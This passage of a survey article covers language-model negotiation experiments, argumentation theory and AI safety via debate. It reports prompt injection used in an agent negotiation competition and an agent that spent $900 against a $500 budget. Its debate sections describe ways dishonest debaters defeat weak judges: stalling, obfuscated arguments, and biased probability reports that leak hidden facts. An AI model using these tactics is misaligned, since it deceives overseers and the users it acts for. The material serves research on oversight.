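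The discount factors mattered more than the choice of model. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, it got 40 per cent of the profit, compared with about 13 per cent in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in equilibrium. The buyer's share moved in the direction the theory predicts but stayed closer to an even split. According to Liang and Xu, patience accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share. However, the four factors in that calculation explain only 15 per cent of the total variation, and they do not include the model provider.

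The prompt also sets an agent's patience as a number, so a principal can bluff by understating the loss from waiting. When a seller actually lost 30 per cent a round by waiting, seven of the nine models earned more if the prompt gave the loss as 10 per cent.

To measure what the messages contributed, Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment with numerical offers alone. Agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the share of possible profit from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent. The differences between providers persisted. So conversation helped a little in this game, but the division depended mostly on the offers. The result is weaker evidence about negotiations in which one side knows something useful to the other and can explain it, like the agent that knew a screw would hold a mirror.

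### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents exchange reasons partly to learn what their counterparts value. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can use that knowledge. A buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, bargained over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each side's utility function had randomly drawn weights. The experiment gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one of them or both, with 100 negotiations in each condition.

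On the scale below, 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract:

| Who was informed | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

On average, informing the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller, but the averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failed negotiations count as zero, the informed seller does even worse and harms itself without benefiting the buyer. The seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56.

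The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract beliefs from the agents' written reasoning, and checked them against the counterpart's five most important features. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs had an accuracy above 0.7. But when agents conceded something they believed the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities. Sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior and got practically the same price as when the buyer conceded. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

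The researchers then required each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals came no closer to Pareto efficiency. Each agent could propose a sensible exchange, but the exchanges did not fit together over several turns.

Amgoud and Vesic's agents re-rank their offers automatically when they accept a new argument, whereas a language-model agent can state what it has learned and then bargain without using it. This weakens part of the case for argumentation-based negotiation. Informing both sides still raised their combined utility from 1.096 to 1.148. Programs built to calculate with their information may be better at claiming value for themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and custom-built Bayesian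 agents in the same games. The Bayesian agents extracted the most value, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected.

### Unequal agents

When firms and consumers delegate bargaining, one side may have a better model or better instructions. Two large trials each examine one of these advantages.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated with every other. The agents bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The 2025 account covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that the number of negotiations had passed 180,000 by the time the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

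All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the prompts. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate each prompt's warmth, meaning how much it stressed friendliness and empathy. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, and in negotiations over several issues they earned more points overall. They earned fewer points when only completed deals counted, while agents with dominant prompts claimed more. The warmer agents' overall advantage therefore came from reaching more deals. The agent that won the competition combined conventional negotiation preparation with techniques specific to language models. Some tactics in the competition, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions to the other model in a message), have no close human equivalent.

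The trial shows that unequal skill at writing prompts can produce unequal results. It is weaker evidence that warmth itself caused the difference, because participants chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have prepared better. The trial's model, GPT-4o-mini, did worst on loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiments, and a stronger model might depend less on its prompt.

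Project Deal varied the model instead. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then had an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

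The market that counted had 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

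Because the models were assigned to people at random, this is good evidence that the model caused the difference. The goods were real, but people carried out only the deals from one of the markets that used Opus alone. The unequal deals were simulated, although the participants did not know this when they judged them.

Those judgements suggest that people may not notice a weak agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Customers in an ordinary market couldn't make even this comparison, because they would see only one version of the negotiation.

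In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. This seems to conflict with the competition's results, but participants in the competition had days to test and refine a strategy, while Project Deal's prompts came from interviews of less than ten minutes. With 69 people, the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

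Other evidence on whether better models have an advantage is mixed. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more in retail negotiations. It also describes an agent that spent $900 on a phone for a user who wanted to spend $500. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of people with four language models, found that better models did not negotiate better. Liang and Xu's results may partly explain the difference. The stronger of two models from the same family tends to win, but when the models come from different providers, their roles and bargaining habits matter too.

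### Bringing back formal structure

Several researchers have tried to recover some of ANAC's clarity while still letting agents negotiate in language. Bergemann and colleagues let agents talk freely, but an offer counts only if the agent makes it through a separate command. A program can then identify who offered what and calculate each side's gain without interpreting the conversation. In 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, one model had both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. It opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to reach a deal. Models that conceded quickly did badly on both measures when they were buyers.

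The same structure makes training possible because each outcome yields a score. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This restored the rate of agreement but reduced their share of the gains somewhat. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to reach agreement. Separating offers from talk makes this mistake measurable, but people still have to decide what to reward.

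*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* adds a program between the agents that checks each message against the rules of a protocol, such as alternating offers, and can repair a faulty message before the other side receives it. The test tasks have known best solutions, so the researchers can measure how far an outcome falls short. In 30 negotiations per condition, structured protocols raised the success rate to 100 per cent, from about 97 per cent with one model and 93.3 per cent with another, a gain of one or two agreements. Checking also made the outcomes less variable.

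Agents that send correct messages may still not behave as the theory assumes. In an auction where bidding one's true value is always a best strategy, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that one model bid its true value in every trial and the other in 3.3 per cent of trials. The method also requires a task that somebody has already formalised and solved. An attempt to extend it to three agents dividing goods succeeded in only 4.2 per cent of trials.

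Neither system evaluates the reasons that agents give. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Dung's framework to evaluate them in negotiations over what new software must do. Five agents represent safety, efficiency, energy use, security and legal responsibility. They negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds, and the system then turns the record into arguments and attacks. A critique attacks the proposal it criticises, and a refinement attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers.

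In the main example, the agents discuss how quickly a self-driving car must combine the data from its sensors:

- a1: the safety agent asks for up to 500 milliseconds, to allow thorough checks.
- a2: the efficiency agent objects that the car has only 30 milliseconds.
- a3: the safety agent proposes a fast path of 30 milliseconds for most cases and a thorough one of 500 for anomalies.
- a4: the efficiency agent demands that the thorough path run in the background, with a fallback.
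- a5: the safety agent includes these conditions in a final design.
- a6: the efficiency agent accepts it.

The rules yield six attacks, and a language model adds one from a6 to a2. Nothing attacks a5 or a6, and together they defeat a2, a3 and a4. Both attackers of a1 are among the defeated arguments, so the grounded extension is {a1, a5, a6}, which contains both the original proposal and the design that replaced it.

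Cheng and colleagues treat a1 as a record of the original intention, which a later step merges into a5, but the result looks more like a fault in the translation. Once the agents replace a requirement, it should stay replaced, but in Dung's framework an attack stops counting when the attacking argument is defeated. The outcome also depends on the attack that the language model added, since without it the objection a2 would return instead of a1. In the main experiments, the threshold for such additions was so strict that it excluded all of them.

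Cheng and colleagues tested the system on five software projects, with and without the argumentation step. The accepted requirements covered 98.2 per cent of the relevant clauses in industry standards without the step and 84.7 per cent with it, though with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant. One cause is that an intermediate version may satisfy a clause that the final version does not repeat. The step also raised the average running time from 55 to 140 seconds.

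In return, people can see why the system accepted a requirement. Three raters scored the justification of 21 requirements at 4.32 out of 5 with argumentation, where they saw the graph of arguments, and 3.07 without it, where they saw only the final list of requirements. This shows that an explanation is better than none, but a plain transcript of the negotiation might have scored as well as the graph. On average, the system could reconstruct a complete history for only 40.9 per cent of accepted requirements.

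Dung's definitions contribute more when attacks form a loop. The usual negotiations in pairs never produced a loop, so the grounded and preferred extensions were the same. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a round in which agents from different pairs criticised each other's accepted proposals. In the car project, the fast path now conflicted with a limit on power. The grounded extension left out both requirements, and the system referred the conflict to a person. Preferred extensions let the system keep either requirement, and it chose the fast path because the project ranked safety and efficiency above energy. Across the five projects, grounded extensions covered 78.3 per cent of the clauses and preferred extensions covered 86.2 per cent.

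## Whether the rules reward honest argument, and debate between AI systems

A self-interested agent may hold back arguments to get a better result, but neither Dung's definitions nor the market simulations of Karunatillake and Jennings allow for this. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (AAMAS 2008), Rahwan and Larson worked out when an agent has no reason to withhold arguments. They used mechanism design, a branch of game theory concerned with designing rules under which self-interested participants produce a good collective result. In an auction, for example, the rules determine whether bidders gain by misstating what an item is worth to them.

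In the model, all agents reveal arguments they hold at the same time, and the judge accepts the grounded extension of everything they reveal. Each agent wants the judge to accept as many of its own arguments as possible, like a politician who loses face whenever a point fails. Agents cannot invent arguments, because Rahwan and Larson assume that a verifier would detect invented ones, but they can hide arguments, which is far harder to detect.

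### When it pays to hide an argument

Suppose a builder demands payment for a roof (argument x2) and for windows (x3). The client answers that the contract expired before the work began (z). An architect says the client renewed the contract by letter (y), but the builder knows the client withdrew this letter (x1). So x1 attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks both x2 and x3.

If the builder reveals everything, x1 enters the grounded extension because nothing attacks it. x1 defeats y, so z survives and defeats both demands for payment. The judge accepts {x1, z}, which includes one of the builder's arguments. If the builder keeps quiet about the withdrawal, y defeats z and the judge accepts {y, x2, x3}. The builder then has two accepted arguments instead of one, and gets paid.

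Rahwan and Larson use the same pattern of attacks, without the building work, to show that their rules are not strategy-proof in general. Rules are strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting or hiding what it knows, whatever the others do. In the example, x1 harms x2 and x3 through a chain of three attacks. An argument indirectly defeats another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from it to the other. The rules are strategy-proof if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own arguments. A new argument can remove an old one from the grounded extension only by directly or indirectly defeating it, so an agent that meets this condition never loses an accepted argument by revealing more.

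Rahwan and Larson also present the condition as necessary, but their proof is just the example, which shows that a party can gain by hiding an argument when the condition fails, not that this always happens. If the builder also had a later renewal signed by the client (x4), which attacks z and nobody can attack, the judge would accept all four of the builder's arguments. The builder would then gain nothing by hiding x1, even though x1 still indirectly defeats x2.

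*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, the 2009 sequel by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, gives an example in which each agent cares about a single focal argument and uses its other arguments only to support it. If agents can hide arguments but not invent them, the rules are strategy-proof as long as no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal argument. If agents can also invent arguments, guaranteeing honesty also requires that no argument an agent lacks directly or indirectly defends its focal argument.

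That requirement is demanding, since it means no lie could help. Dung's example of two speakers arguing fails it, because a speaker who wants i1 accepted can break the deadlock by calling the other government terrorist without any grounds for the charge.

Preferred extensions cause a further problem because there may be several, and the judge has to choose one. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* (Pan, Larson and Rahwan, 2010) requires that the choice not depend on the names of the agents or arguments. Under this requirement, no fixed rule can pick a winner when two agents each have one argument and the arguments attack each other. A random choice treats both sides alike but can reward an agent for hiding arguments. In an example with seven agents, one agent's focal argument has a 1 in 3 chance of acceptance if the agent reveals everything, and a 1 in 2 chance if it hides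 its other argument. Neither of its arguments indirectly defeats the other, so the condition that works for the grounded extension does not prevent this.

Pan and colleagues prove that random choice is safe against hiding if no path of attacks, in any direction, connects an agent's focal argument with its other arguments. But in that case the other arguments cannot affect whether the agent gets what it wants. A better solution is the ideal extension, the largest admissible set that every preferred extension contains. It is always unique, and the 2009 conditions work for it too. A judge who doubts the parties' candour therefore has a reason to evaluate their arguments cautiously.

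### Two debaters and a weaker judge

All these results rely on a judge who knows which arguments attack which. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that does not require this knowledge. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, which stops working when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The paper suggests having two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to maximise its chance of winning.

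The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their example, the debaters argue about where to go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that each side considers its strongest, not a full comparison of destinations.

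AI debate also offers some protection against hiding information. The builder could suppress the withdrawn letter because nobody else in the dispute knew about it. If both debaters have the same information, each can expose what the other leaves out and has an incentive to do so.

To show how much a weak judge could learn, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a polynomial-time program, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer only easy questions. With one adviser, it can also check solutions it could not find itself. With two debaters who play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

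Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers, and how many lie in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two smaller counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the smaller counts must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge has checked 20 additions and one number instead of more than a million numbers.

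Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trained systems to answer every question in PSPACE. In their one small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by the debaters. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could select pixels but not falsify them, so the experiment did not test whether the judge could detect lies.

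### A game with fixed attacks

Argumentation researchers had already turned the grounded extension into a game for two players. In Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, a proponent claims that an argument must hold, and an opponent raises counterarguments but must concede once the proponent has answered them. In Dung's quarrel, the proponent starts with i1 and the opponent replies with a. The proponent answers with i2, which nothing attacks. The opponent must then concede i2, withdraw a and concede i1, so the proponent wins. Without i2, the proponent could answer a only by repeating i1, which the rules forbid, so the proponent would lose.

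Caminada proves that the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. A single win proves that the argument belongs there, but a loss may only mean that the proponent played badly.

In both games, a short exchange between opponents can reveal something about a much larger set of arguments. Caminada's framework fixes the attacks in advance, so the moves alone determine the winner, but in AI debate the judge has to decide whether the remark about the passport rules out Bali, and may get this wrong. A win over a weak opponent also proves little. Caminada's game tests whether an argument is defensible, while AI debate is supposed to find the true answer.

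Neither source draws this comparison. Caminada wrote before the AI debate proposal, and Irving and colleagues explain their game through Go and complexity theory. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, consider Dung's frameworks less relevant to AI debate. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) links Dung's theory to debate between language models, but notes that abstract frameworks assume fixed arguments and relations, whereas real debaters construct arguments as they go. A system could extract the attacks from a transcript, as Cheng and colleagues did for software requirements, but the verdict would then depend on how well it extracted them.

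### How a false answer can win

Kovařík and Carey study a simple model in which debaters can reveal only true facts, one per turn, to a judge who hears a limited number of turns. If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, if the question is whether all 20 bolts in a machine are sound and each debater has ten turns, the honest debater can show the judge only ten bolts, and the other debater can avoid showing the rest.

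A dishonest debater can also stall by raising plausible problems that each take a turn to answer, until the judge's patience runs out. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if its outcome depends heavily on the order of speaking.

Limited computing power causes another difficulty. The 2018 theory assumed that the honest debater could simulate exponentially many steps of a computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. However, these protocols cover a narrower range of problems.

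They do not solve the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater may break a false claim into many smaller claims so that only one is false and neither debater can work out which. The standard example concerns prime numbers. Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes, but Alice claims it is prime. She splits the possible divisors into many ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime, but the test does not produce a divisor. He knows that Alice is wrong about one of the ranges but not which one, so the debate cannot locate the error.

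*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has Bob estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice has to challenge one of the estimates. If she can't tell which claim is false either, she can't exploit Bob's ignorance. The method requires stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of them support it, so Alice is wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from the two thirds she cites, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding an error. If Alice had instead said that 50 of 99 papers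 support the claim, a single error could overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The debate can continue in the same way about the paper that Bob picks. With three such levels, Bob has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 chance of reaching an error. About 300 repetitions would give a 99 per cent chance of finding one, whereas checking all 99 smaller claims at each level would cover 970,299 claims.

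Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol, the standard Rahwan and Larson used for argumentation. In the 2025 protocol, Bob can beat any dishonest strategy but may need a different reply to each one. The new guarantee also holds for every question, while the 2025 protocol's holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these problems.

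However, the protocol excludes fragile arguments, including many good ones. A proof whose 100 steps must all be correct would be far too sensitive for the limit in the example. The theory also uses human judgements as its standard, so it cannot protect against mistakes that people make consistently.

Even a correct verdict may not be enough, because a debater can often win with several different sets of true statements (Holland, Zhu and Xue, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, September 2026). For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The car seller who mentioned only convenient facts had the same freedom.

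Holland and colleagues analyse the 2023 protocol, in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other may challenge inaccurate ones. A debater can shift every report slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect who wins, but over many rounds they can reveal the fact. As a partial remedy, the opponent may also challenge a persistent bias across several rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can detect a bias one tenth as large, but gives the judge more work. The analysis measures how much a transcript reveals, not whether it misleads anyone, so it identifies an opportunity for manipulation without demonstrating harm.

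### Experiments with human and AI judges

Experiments have produced mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early studies, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate did help when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained by debating copies of themselves. In more recent training, some debaters have also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

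In experiments from October 2026, Carro and colleagues collected judgements from 507 people and several language models. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the people began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

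These are the shares of correct judgements, with no beliefs planted in the AI judges:

| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
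| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: the gains for people in the ordinary debate and for GPT-5.2, and the loss for Gemma.

The human result is encouraging but modest. People ended only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and because they started below it, fresh guesses alone would have raised their score. Another group started at 52.0 per cent and reached 63.0 after a debate, which suggests a real benefit, though the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since 61.3 per cent of all judgements after the debate were correct across the two groups, compared with 75 per cent of those made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100.

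The contrast in the title is too sharp when the judges are AI models. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. When the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to start from a false belief, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and that of GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps its false belief may simply be following the instruction. They also used debaters without special training and assigned them their positions, so the experiment does not test the perfect play that the theory assumes.

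Groups of judges did better when they voted than when they had to agree. Among people, votes weighted by confidence were correct 65.3 per cent of the time after a debate, up from 45.8 per cent before it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced the share of correct decisions from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion without a required consensus raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. These judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.
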